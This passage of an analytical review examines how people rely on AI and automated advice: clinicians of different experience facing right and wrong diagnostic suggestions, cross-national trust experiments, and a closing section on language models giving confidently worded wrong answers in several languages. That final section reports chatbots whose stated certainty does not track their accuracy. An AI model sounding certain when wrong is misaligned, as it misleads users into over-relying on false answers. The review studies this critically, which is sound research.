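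Without the software, the three experience groups judged these harmless spots almost identically. The inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments, the moderately experienced in 18 and the very experienced in 19. When they could see the software's false alarms, the figures were 7, 14 and 19. Unaided skill on these spots therefore can't explain the difference between the groups. The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false alarms, up from 9.

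The same inexperienced readers gained the most from the software's correct marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though not statistically significantly. The very experienced readers had found 94% of the aneurysms alone, so they had little room to improve.

Each group had only three people, so one unusual trainee could have produced much of the result. The readers may also have acted on some false alarms without believing them. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A senior doctor may feel safer overruling the software than a trainee does.

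A study of autism diagnosis found a more dramatic result, but from even less evidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to diagnose children from written records, with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never correct, while fully trained clinicians were correct 67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that the two groups together made only about ten decisions with wrong suggestions.

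*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) had more participants, but each saw only three examinations. It compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-ray images and sometimes interpret them. Participants looked for injuries or disease in X-rays of arms and hands. They answered alone, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict. The AI was a real system, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used in the study.

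On examinations that the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. On those it got right, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and radiographers' by 14.7. So students seem to have lost more from wrong advice without gaining more from right advice. They also said more often that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% of responses, against 19.3%). However, the evidence that wrong advice harmed students more is weak, because it rests on 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Rainey and colleagues also gave each examination equal weight, and the gap is smaller if each decision has equal weight, with falls of 6.4 and 4.1 points.

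### Ear infections and a ratio that misleads

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons, with 259 participants. Swedish primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed eardrums in 21 photographs as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind them. They then saw the same photographs with advice from an invented AI, which was wrong on three.

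Hedman and colleagues, who used the dominance view of reliance, calculated an "automation bias" score by dividing the number of right answers that people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept. The score was 1.2 (174 ÷ 148) across all participants. It fell steadily with experience, from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work. Because 0.9 is below 1, the researchers concluded that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

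That doesn't follow. A score of 1 means that people gave up half of their right answers, and a score of 0.9 means about 47%. On the three photographs with wrong advice, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, the largest fall of any group in percentage points. They were still more accurate than the others afterwards because their accuracy had been higher to begin with.

Converting the published scores into shares gives a clearer picture:

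| | Students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all photographs, alone | 64% | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| Accuracy on all photographs, with AI | 74% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, with AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice (calculated) | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
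| Wrong answers corrected after right advice (calculated) | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

More experienced doctors gave up fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones. General caution about AI would have lowered both figures, so the pattern suggests that experience made doctors better at telling right advice from wrong. That ability was still poor overall, and students were more likely to give up a right answer after wrong advice than to correct a wrong answer after right advice. This is partly because the three photographs with wrong advice were unusually hard, even for people working alone. With only three such photographs, the percentages might be quite different on another set.

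Men and women gave up right answers equally often (both had an automation bias score of 1.2), so they over-relied on the AI to the same degree. But men under-relied on it more, sticking to about 55% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, compared with about 45% for women. With the AI's help, women were correct on 77% of the photographs and men on 73%, a significant difference that was absent when they worked alone. Experience doesn't explain women's higher accuracy, because a larger share of the women were students. These results may not hold for other tasks.

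More experienced clinicians don't always make better use of correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet's lining. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a wrong answer after correct advice, and more likely to abandon a correct answer that the AI had agreed with. Teaching experts only to be wary of AI could make this worse.

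### 140 radiologists and no effect of experience

The experiments so far mostly suggest that experience matters, at least for wrong advice. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reached a different result with a much larger group of specialists, using data from 140 radiologists and 324 patients. For each chest X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They made some estimates unaided and others with the probabilities from a real AI model that was about as accurate as qualified radiologists. Thirty-three of the radiologists read all their X-rays both ways.

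The reference answer was the average of five senior chest radiologists' estimates. A participant's error was the distance from that average, and the benefit of AI was their error without AI minus their error with it. For example, a radiologist who was off by 10 points without AI and 9 points with it had a benefit of 1.

The effect of AI help varied between people. Averaged over all the findings, it ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray showed anything abnormal, the range was much wider, from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

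Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would benefit, using three facts about each radiologist:

- whether they had more than six years of experience, which was the median
- whether they specialised in chest radiology
- whether they had used AI tools before

None of these three facts made a significant difference, alone or combined. The researchers also split the radiologists by how much they benefited, to see how much variation there was to predict. The upper half gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half lost 0.36, a gap of 0.83. When the researchers split them by the three facts combined, the group expected to benefit more gained 0.07 and the group expected to benefit less gained 0.09.

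This is good evidence that the three facts are of little use for deciding who should get the software, but weaker evidence that experience has no effect. Each of those last two averages has a margin of error of about ±0.32 points, so a real difference of a few tenths of a point could have gone undetected.

### Why weaker readers seem to gain more

Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill, so Yu and colleagues also measured skill directly, as a radiologist's error without AI. When this error and the benefit from AI are calculated from the same readings, regression to the mean produces a strong but spurious association between them. A radiologist whose unaided error was one point higher seemed to gain about 0.36 points more from AI.

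Two hypothetical radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points alone and 9 points with AI, so the true benefit of AI is 1 point for each.

1. Both read a batch of X-rays alone. One is unlucky and scores an error of 12. The other is lucky and scores 8.
2. Both read with AI. Their luck doesn't carry over, and both score 9.
3. The apparent benefits are 12 − 9 = 3 for the unlucky radiologist and 8 − 9 = −1 for the lucky one.
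4. The unlucky radiologist looks both weaker and more helped by AI. The lucky one looks stronger and harmed by it.

The same luck affects both a radiologist's measured skill and their measured benefit. Across many radiologists, this makes low skill appear linked to high benefit even if there is no real link.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring skill and benefit on separate cases. Suppose they use the first batch only to measure skill, and have both radiologists read a second batch without AI to measure benefit. The two still look different in skill, but their luck on the second batch is independent of their luck on the first. On average, both therefore score 10 alone and 9 with AI, an apparent benefit of 1 each.

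The algebra gives the size of the illusion. Let u be a radiologist's true average error alone, a the true average error with AI, and e the luck in the measured error alone. If the researchers use the same cases for both purposes, the slope that links unaided error to benefit is:

slope = [Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] ÷ [Var(u) + Var(e)]

Cov(u − a, u) measures the real tendency of benefit to rise with unaided error. Var(e), the variance of the luck, does not belong in the numerator, and using separate cases removes it. Without separate cases, if there were no real tendency and luck made up a quarter of the variation in measured errors, the slope would still be 0.25. Even with separate cases, luck stays in the denominator and makes real links look weaker. Yu and colleagues corrected for that separately.

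With separate cases, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. Weaker radiologists may therefore benefit slightly more, but the data don't establish this. Radiologists who performed better without AI mostly still performed better with it.

This problem affects any claim that "weak performers gain most" if the researchers used the same answers to identify the weak performers and to measure their gain. It doesn't affect the comparisons of trainees with specialists, because years of training don't depend on luck in the test. The aircraft experiments also avoided it, since they measured skill on practice planes and switching on later ones.

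### How far the results conflict

Dratsch and colleagues found an effect of experience and Yu and colleagues didn't, in large part because they measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared the groups on wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues compared them on the net effect of all the advice, nearly all of which was good. Yu and colleagues' data include 176,130 estimates where the AI was less than 20 points from the reference answer, and only 371 where it was more than 80 points away. Regression to the mean can't explain why the two studies' findings differ.

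A net effect can hide a large difference in over-reliance. Suppose right advice raises juniors' accuracy by 8 points and seniors' by 5, while wrong advice lowers it by 40 and 13. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the net gains are identical:

- juniors: 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40 = 3.2 points
- seniors: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 13 = 3.2 points

In an invented example where the AI is right only 70% of the time, juniors lose 6.4 points and seniors lose 0.4. Hedman and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real clinicians. Their four experience groups gained between 10 and 12 points overall, which suggests that experience made no difference, but the share of right answers that clinicians gave up fell with experience, from 58% to 47%.

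In Yu and colleagues' data, when the AI was off by more than 80 points, radiologists' errors were about 17 points larger with its help than without it. The published analysis doesn't show whether senior radiologists were affected less in those cases. Answering that would require measuring the interaction between experience and the AI's error, and 371 estimates spread over 140 people and 15 findings might be too few.

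Other differences between the studies matter too:

| Study | People | AI | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | simulated | "inexperienced" radiologists | over 15 years on average |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | real | trainees with up to 1 year in radiology | certified neuroradiologists |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 | simulated | trainees in years 1–3 | trainees in years 4–5 |
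| Rainey and colleagues | 94 | real | students | all qualified radiographers |
| Hedman and colleagues | 259 | simulated | medical students | 11 years or more |
| Yu and colleagues | 140 | real | radiologists with up to 6 years | radiologists with over 6 years |

Simulated AI lets researchers include as many errors as they need, but it may exaggerate the harm. A simulated system can be wrong about a case that no real system would miss, and participants who have just seen ten correct suggestions have little reason to expect the error. Simulation can't fully explain the differences, because Kim and colleagues found one of the sharpest with real software, although they also chose the scans so that false alarms were common.

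Sample size probably matters more. The most striking contrasts come from the experiments with 9, 20, 21 and 27 people. The much larger ear-infection experiment found a moderate difference by experience. Small experiments can detect only large differences, so their significant results tend to overstate the true difference. A researcher planning a new comparison would be safer expecting a difference like the 11 points found for ear infections than the 26 points found for mammography.

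The groups labelled "experienced" also have little in common. Yu and colleagues recruited participants from remote-reading companies and a Vietnamese hospital group and split them at six years of experience, so some radiologists with five years are compared with others who have eight. If most of the protection against wrong advice comes from first learning the task, this split would not show it. The mammography results fit that explanation badly, since the moderately experienced readers did almost as poorly as the inexperienced. But the split could also hide a benefit that comes later, because it groups people with seven years of experience with people who have twenty.

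The kind of experience clinicians have may matter more than how long they have worked. The trainees who resisted misleading risk estimates had done a rotation in breast radiology. In the aneurysm experiment, false alarms swayed qualified general radiologists more than neuroradiologists, though the numbers are tiny. Specialists can also be near-beginners at a particular task. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI raised emergency medicine specialists' results by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung. However, specialising in chest radiology didn't predict who benefited in Yu and colleagues' data, but that was again a test of net benefit.

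### A check from studies of fractures

There is more evidence on net benefit. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled 17 studies of clinicians who looked for fractures with and without AI. They classed clinicians as senior if they were certified specialists or had more than five years of practice, and as junior otherwise.

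With AI, juniors found an additional 21% of all fractures (95% confidence interval 14 to 28), and seniors an additional 10% (−2 to 23). Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant, but this is not convincing, because a simple comparison of the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.13. In many of the studies, half of the images showed fractures, far more than clinicians see in practice.

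The larger gain for juniors is still plausible. They miss more fractures without AI, so they have more to gain, and comparing clinicians by career stage avoids the illusion that Yu and colleagues exposed. In the aneurysm experiment, too, inexperienced readers gained the most from correct marks. However, after adjusting for the type of scan, Zhang and colleagues found that juniors with AI were still less accurate than seniors with AI.

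The pooled results can't show whether juniors are more easily misled when the AI is wrong. There was no sign that their gains came with more false alarms, as the share of unbroken bones that they correctly cleared rose by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −5 to 7. But that share covers every image without a fracture, including the many on which the AI was right, so errors caused by wrong advice would barely change it. If the AI raised a false alarm on 5% of those images, and juniors wrongly accepted half of the false alarms that they would have dismissed alone, the share would fall by at most 2.5 points, which the interval is too wide to rule out.

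## Trust and advice-taking compared across countries

Different responses to the same advice are harder to explain between countries than between clinicians at different career stages, who at least share a profession. People in different countries may differ in language, schooling and familiarity with the task as well as in culture. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country aircraft study doesn't explain national differences, because it used nationality only as a control variable. The experiments that do compare countries mostly measure how much people trust or follow advice. Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, also recorded whether the advice was right.

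### Drone control in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Chien tested 360 university students, 120 in each country. All had gone to school in the country they represented, and none had used air traffic control software before. Each student supervised five simulated drones. When a drone reached a target area, the student searched an image for an enemy object and decided whether to fire. Meanwhile, the student had to keep the drones from crossing each other's paths or flying through danger zones.

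An automated "target finder" put colored borders on the images. Red meant that the image probably contained the target, yellow that it might, and green that it probably didn't. If the border was red or yellow, the finder also drew a box around the suspected target. Students could wait three seconds for a sharper picture before deciding. After they decided, the program told them whether they were correct.

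Chien varied the finder's reliability and the students' workload:

- Red and green cues were right 80% of the time for everyone. Yellow cues were right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half.
- Every student completed one ten-minute session at normal speed and one with the drones flying twice as fast, which brought more images to judge and more possible collisions.

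In a questionnaire before the task, students rated their trust in automation in general, with smartphones as the example. Americans trusted it most and Turkish students least. After using the target finder, Turkish students also trusted it least, while Americans and Taiwanese gave it similar ratings. Students trusted the more reliable finder more. *The effect of culture on trust in automation* (2018), a journal article on this part of the experiment, reports that reliability and workload had broadly consistent effects in the three countries, though initial trust and the size of some effects differed. For example, Taiwanese and Turkish students trusted the finder more at double speed, but Americans showed no detectable increase.

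Students in all three countries followed about two-thirds of the finder's suggestions, even though their trust in it differed. At double speed they followed fewer suggestions, although their trust was, if anything, higher. Across all sessions, the correlation between trusting the finder and following its suggestions was only 0.14, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in following. Among Turkish students the correlation was 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero.

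The groups followed equally often, but they did not make equally many mistakes:

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust before the task (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Suggestions followed | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Wrong suggestions followed, out of all suggestions | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of all suggestions | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Over-reliance, out of wrong suggestions (calculated) | 30% | 34% | 38% |
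| Under-reliance, out of right suggestions (calculated) | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Sharper picture requested | 48% | 51% | 42% |

Chien reports over-reliance and under-reliance as shares of all suggestions, but they can also be calculated as shares of the wrong and right suggestions, respectively. The Americans followed 66% of all suggestions. This included 12% that were wrong, so the other 54% were right. They also rejected 6% that were right, so 60% of all suggestions were right and 40% were wrong. The Americans therefore followed 12 ÷ 40 = 30% of the wrong suggestions (over-reliance) and rejected 6 ÷ 60 = 10% of the right ones (under-reliance). These rates are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

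In signal detection terms, the three groups were about equally willing to follow the finder, with a c of around −0.4 in each, but they differed in discrimination, with a d′ of about 1.8 for the Americans, 1.7 for the Taiwanese and 1.4 for the Turkish students. The Turkish students over-relied the most, although a researcher who had only the questionnaires would probably have predicted that they would follow less and therefore over-rely less.

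The statistical tests for these differences seem to treat each student's two sessions as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The gap between Turkish students and the others is large enough to remain after correcting for this, but its cause is much less clear.

Chien's figures for "appropriate reliance" are 82%, 80% and 76%, the same as the shares of images that the three groups judged correctly. The two measures must match when there are only two options. As in the mammogram experiment, nobody answered without advice, so a group that was worse at spotting targets would also appear worse at using the finder.

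Turkish students seem to have found the whole simulation harder. When they had no automated help steering the drones, their average damage score from conflicts between drones was 22, compared with 16 for each of the other groups. They also asked for the sharper picture less often. They may have been too busy to check, or they may have been content to go along with the finder. Only the second would be a difference in reliance, and it would be surprising given their low trust.

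The steering task produced a different national pattern. Among students who received suggested routes with no explanation, the Taiwanese accepted 11.3 routes on average, the Americans 6.6 and the Turkish students 4.3. Students who also saw the predicted conflict highlighted on the map accepted more routes, and the countries no longer differed significantly (14.7, 13.4 and 13.0). This would be a useful interaction effect, since it suggests that showing people the reason for advice can shrink a national difference. But Chien compared the countries separately under each design, which is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the gap shrank. He also counted how many routes students accepted but did not assess whether accepting them was wise.

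Chien explains the differences by culture, using a theory that sorts societies by whether they emphasise dignity (the United States), face (Taiwan) or honour (Turkey). Judging by the students' own answers, though, nationality seems a poor guide to values. In data that the psychologist Geert Hofstede collected from IBM employees around 1970, Americans were the least averse to uncertainty of the three nationalities and Turks the most accepting of unequal power. Among Chien's students, Americans were the most averse and Turks the least accepting.

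### A task that is harder in one country

If a task is harder for people in one country, they will reasonably take more advice for that reason alone. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, argue that this undermined the only earlier published experiment to compare advice-taking between countries directly. In that experiment, Mercier and colleagues (2012) found that Japanese students took more advice than French students and more often adopted it completely. But some questions drew on Western general knowledge, such as the year Marilyn Monroe died, and the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate, so they had more reason to take advice.

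Schultze and Chen wanted a task that didn't depend on what people had learned growing up, so they asked participants to play a meteorologist estimating the yearly rainfall in unnamed regions. For each region, participants saw three or six measurements from equally precise instruments with random errors, so the best estimate was the average of the measurements. Participants then saw a colleague's estimate and the number of separate measurements it was based on (also three or six), and gave a final estimate.

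With estimates on a scale, a person can follow advice partly. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

Someone who first estimates 1,000 millimetres, is advised 1,200 and settles on 1,080 has given the advice a weight of 40%. The rainfall task has a correct weight, which is the adviser's share of all the measurements. If each person has three measurements, the correct weight is 50%. If the adviser has six and the participant three, it is 67%, and in the reverse case it is 33%. Each combination came up equally often, so the correct weight averaged 50%.

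Schultze and Chen gave the task to 149 German and 142 Chinese university students, who all saw the same numbers. The two groups' first estimates were equally close to the average of the measurements they had seen, so the task seems to have been equally hard for both. The Chinese students still gave the advice more weight, 44% on average compared with 37% for the Germans. The German students most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese students most often averaged it with their own first estimate.

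On average, then, the weight the Chinese students gave the advice was closer to the correct one, but the Germans were better at adjusting theirs when the amount of information changed. When the adviser had six measurements instead of three, the correct weight rose by about 17 percentage points. The Germans raised theirs by 9 points and the Chinese by 5. When the participants had six measurements instead of three, the correct weight fell by the same amount. The Germans lowered theirs by 4 points, and the Chinese didn't lower theirs at all. Comparing only the average weights would have missed this difference.

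The gap between the national average weights, 44% and 37%, would add only about 2 millimetres of error, whereas using the advice at either weight would remove about 27 or more. These figures assume that the participant and the adviser each have three measurements. A participant who averages their own measurements correctly then has a typical error of 100 millimetres without advice. Always giving the advice a weight of 50% reduces that to 70.7, while 44% gives 71.2 and 37% gives 73.1. Real participants had larger errors than these constant weights would produce, because many ignored the advice completely in some rounds and adopted it completely in others.

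The seven-point gap is also small compared with the variation within each country. Schultze and Chen report that average weights range from under 20% to almost 80% in published experiments with Germans, and from 24% to 65% in those with Chinese participants. The task evidently matters far more than which of these two countries the participants come from. Other confounds also remain. The German students were five years older on average, and Schultze and Chen acknowledge that the Chinese students may have felt more obliged to make an effort for the experimenter.

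The experiment has limited bearing on AI because its instructions described the adviser as a fictional colleague, simulated by a computer to behave like a typical participant. Chinese students' greater openness to such a colleague doesn't show that they would be more open to a chatbot or a diagnostic system, whose workings are harder to imagine. But the lesson about difficulty does apply to AI. If a study has people answer questions about American tax law or European history with help from a chatbot, participants from elsewhere may follow the chatbot's advice more because they know less about the subject, and a researcher could mistake this for a cultural preference for AI. Unfamiliarity could also explain part of the Turkish students' results, if they had less experience with simulations like Chien's.

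### Humanlike chatbots

The same chatbot design could also have opposite effects on trust in different countries. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested this in two experiments with 3,500 people. Participants chatted for a few minutes in their national language with OpenAI's GPT-4o, mostly about everyday subjects such as food.

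In the first experiment, participants in ten countries rated how human the chatbot seemed, from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers noticed this split only after seeing the scores.

Only the second experiment tested trust. It covered six of the countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil), with 400 people in each. Each participant used a chatbot with a humanlike style, a sociable manner, both or neither. In the humanlike style, the chatbot had a name, used emojis and informal language, and varied its response speed. In the sociable manner, it was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality.

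To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth 2.5 cents each, to keep or send to the AI. Any points sent were tripled, and the AI then decided how many to return. A participant who sent 40 points and got 60 back would end up with 120, counting the 60 they had kept.

The chatbot with both features seemed more human than the one with neither, by about 0.4 on the five-point scale, but participants sent the two chatbots almost exactly the same number of points (p = 0.97). They wrote longer messages to the chatbot with both features, apparently because it wrote longer messages to them.

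The countries differed mainly in what participants reported. Brazilians said they trusted the more humanlike AI more, and were more inclined to use it again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants scored lower on all three measures when the chatbot had the humanlike style without the sociable manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly label these country results exploratory, because with six countries, three altered chatbots and several outcomes, a few differences would reach statistical significance by chance. The results for Brazil and Japan justify another experiment, but not yet designing different chatbots for the two countries.

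The points game also measures a kind of trust that has little to do with advice. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so they had to judge whether it would share them. A person could reasonably send it nothing and still trust its cooking advice. The experiment gave participants no correct or incorrect advice to follow, so it can't show whether humanlike design causes over-reliance in any country.

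### Choices without a right answer

Other comparisons gave people advice from an AI, but on choices where no option was clearly correct. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared 302 people in India with 351 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Participants commanded simulated drone missions to rescue people or stop terrorist attacks, with advice from an AI in one mission and a human expert in another. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options. One option might save more lives on average, while another offered a better chance of saving at least one person.

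OECD participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert by about half a point, while Indian participants rated the human as more capable by about a quarter of a point. Both groups considered the human more morally trustworthy. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and several attitudes. However, they recruited the two groups from different online platforms. The Indian participants were ten years older on average, 24% of them were women compared with 58% of the OECD group, and 81% had studied mathematics compared with 36%. Statistical controls may not fully correct for such large differences between the samples.

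Agrawal and colleagues measured reliance by whether participants chose the option the adviser recommended. The missions had no clearly best option by design, which makes them suitable for studying moral choices under pressure. Without a best option, following the AI more often is neither better nor worse.

The same difficulty arises in writing. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails in their own language to a boss, asking for a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first without AI and could call up an AI draft for each of the other two. One draft was in a direct style more typical of American emails, and the other was in an indirect, apologetic style more typical of Japanese ones. The researchers measured reliance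 as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft.

Japanese participants took 90.4% of their final email from the draft when it was indirect and 86.9% when it was direct, so they kept more of the draft that matched their own culture's style. Americans took 94.5% from the direct draft and 93.7% from the indirect one, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups kept so much that the mismatched draft changed how they wrote. Compared with their unaided emails, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer apologies, hedges and other markers of indirectness per 100 words with the direct draft, and Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect one.

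Americans look slightly more reliant on AI than the Japanese from these shares, but the analysis includes only people who called up both drafts, which 97% of the Japanese and 64% of the Americans did. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to write in their own words or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. If an email written without a draft counts as 0%, and people who called up only one draft kept as much of it as everyone else did, the Americans took between 60% and 69% of their text from AI, and the Japanese about 86%. Which country relies more therefore depends on whether reliance includes the decision to consult the AI. Sakai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Indians accepted 25% of the AI suggestions that appeared as they typed, and Americans accepted 19%.

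These shares don't show who relied on the AI appropriately. Keeping 90% of a draft saves time, but it is a mistake if the draft would offend the boss. Testing for appropriate reliance would require asking Japanese and American bosses to judge the emails, or planting factual errors in the drafts and counting how many people corrected them.

### What managers say they would do

Running experiments with real tasks across many countries is expensive, so researchers often describe a situation and ask people how they would respond. *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) did this with 172 managers in seven countries. Managers relied more on AI in "tighter" cultures, which have strong social norms and little tolerance for breaking them. In those cultures, reliance rose further when the government endorsed AI.

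The idea is plausible, and the other experiments in this section did not cover what governments say about AI. But respondents had nothing at stake in an imagined decision, and their answers may not match what a manager would do with a real budget. This problem could be worse for tightness than for other traits, because people who feel strong pressure to follow norms may also feel pressure to give an approved answer, particularly after reading that their government supports AI. Tightness could then raise reported reliance without changing behaviour. Chien's students give reason for caution, since their national ranking on trust did not predict how often they followed the target finder.

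Seven countries are also very few for a claim about culture. The study had 172 managers, about 25 per country, but tightness is a property of the country, so the evidence about tightness is closer to seven observations than to 172. Any other difference between the countries that correlates with tightness, such as how widely companies already use AI, could produce the same result.

Of these comparisons, only Chien's measured how often people followed right and wrong advice from a machine, and it didn't separate this from their skill at the task. In Schultze and Chen's rainfall task, the correct level of reliance was known and participants gave a first estimate, but the adviser was a simulated colleague. Researchers could combine the two fairly simply by presenting the rainfall adviser as an AI, varying the quality of its estimates, and checking whether people in each country give more weight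 to the better ones.

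## Confident chatbot answers in different languages

Testing the same people in two languages is one way to separate the effect of language from other differences between countries. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou did this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). Their bilingual participants saw the opening words of answers in English and in French, German or Japanese, and chose whether to rely on each answer. The researchers also measured how often chatbots were confidently wrong in each language.

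### Words of certainty and doubt

Linguists call phrases such as "I'm certain it's" and "it might be" epistemic markers, because they convey how sure the speaker is. Strengtheners express certainty or near-certainty, and weakeners express doubt. Moderate markers, such as "it is most likely", lie in between. An answer with no marker ("The answer is...") is a plain statement.

The same phrase can convey a different level of confidence in another language. Rathi and colleagues cite research finding that English and French speakers mostly use expressions of moderate certainty, while Japanese speakers hedge routinely and German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of strong certainty. Where hedging is routine, readers have less reason to take "I think" as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

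To see how chatbots use these phrases, the researchers gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The models answered in five languages (the four above and Mandarin). Chatbots rarely add markers unprompted, so each prompt included ten sample answers, half of them certain and half unsure. Three people per language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and software trained on those ratings classified Llama's. The researchers then calculated:

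overconfidence rate = wrong answers with a strengthener ÷ all answers with a strengthener

For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English, 15 or 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Llama's rates were much higher. Setting them beside each model's overall error rate helps to explain why:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
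| GPT-4o: all answers that were wrong | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
| Small Llama: confident answers that were wrong | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Small Llama: all answers that were wrong | 40.6% | 62.8% | 77.0% | 68.7% |

The small Llama model was wrong about as often when it sounded certain as it was overall, so its wording gave almost no indication of whether an answer was correct. Its high overconfidence rate in German therefore reflects poor accuracy in German, not a more confident style. GPT-4o's confident answers were somewhat more reliable than its answers overall.

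Some of the accuracy gap may come from the test. People had checked the Japanese translations, but the French, German and Mandarin versions came straight from Google Translate, and translation errors can lower a model's score. The small Llama model got only 23% of the German questions right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something besides weak German may have gone wrong.

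GPT-4o also included the requested marker in only 29% of its English answers, compared with 89% of its French ones, and the researchers dropped the answers without one. If it tended to leave out the marker on harder or easier questions, the rates for the two languages are based on different kinds of question. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots.

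### How bilingual people responded

For *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recruited 45 people for each of the three language pairs, all of whom reported advanced proficiency. Each person saw hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", 30 in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question was the beginning of an AI's response, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose either to use the response or to look up the answer later. The researchers designed the task this way so that people would have to base their choice on the response's wording.

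Participants relied on 78.9% of confidently worded answers in Japanese, 66.3% in English, 61.9% in German and 54.5% in French, an average of 65.4%. In every language, they relied on confidently worded answers more than on those worded with moderate confidence or uncertainty.

The English figure pools all three groups, so subtracting it from the others doesn't show how the same people changed between languages. Rathi and colleagues report that comparison separately:

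| | Confident | Moderate or doubtful | Plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, compared with English | about the same | about the same | lower |
| German, compared with English | lower | about the same | lower |
| Japanese, compared with English | higher | higher | no clear difference reported |

French speakers thus relied on confident answers about equally often in both languages, although their rate in French is 12 points below the pooled English rate. Their rate in English must also have been only about 55%, which puts the other two groups at about 72% in English. Most of the apparent gap between French and English is therefore a difference between groups of people. The Japanese result is better evidence that language has an effect, because it comes from the same people answering in both languages.

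The comparison between languages rests on few phrases. Each person saw five strengtheners (phrases expressing confidence) and five weakeners (phrases expressing doubt) per language, and the phrases in a category were not translations of one another. Raters classed the Japanese for "I think it's X" as weak, but its German equivalent as moderate. Participants may have relied more on weakly worded Japanese answers partly because phrases like "I think it's X" express less doubt than "it could be X", a typical English weakener.

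Ignoring words of doubt is a mistake only if hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. Both Llama models' answers were about equally accurate however confidently they were worded, so ignoring the hedges was not a mistake.

For the same reason, a reliance rate of 65% isn't by itself evidence that people relied too much. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou and colleagues gave players a point for relying on a right answer, took one away for relying on a wrong answer and gave nothing for looking it up. Under this scoring, relying raises a player's expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. If GPT-4o's confident answers were as accurate on geography as on the exam questions, players should have relied on all of them. They should have relied on none of the small Llama model's confident answers in Japanese, about 70% of which were wrong.

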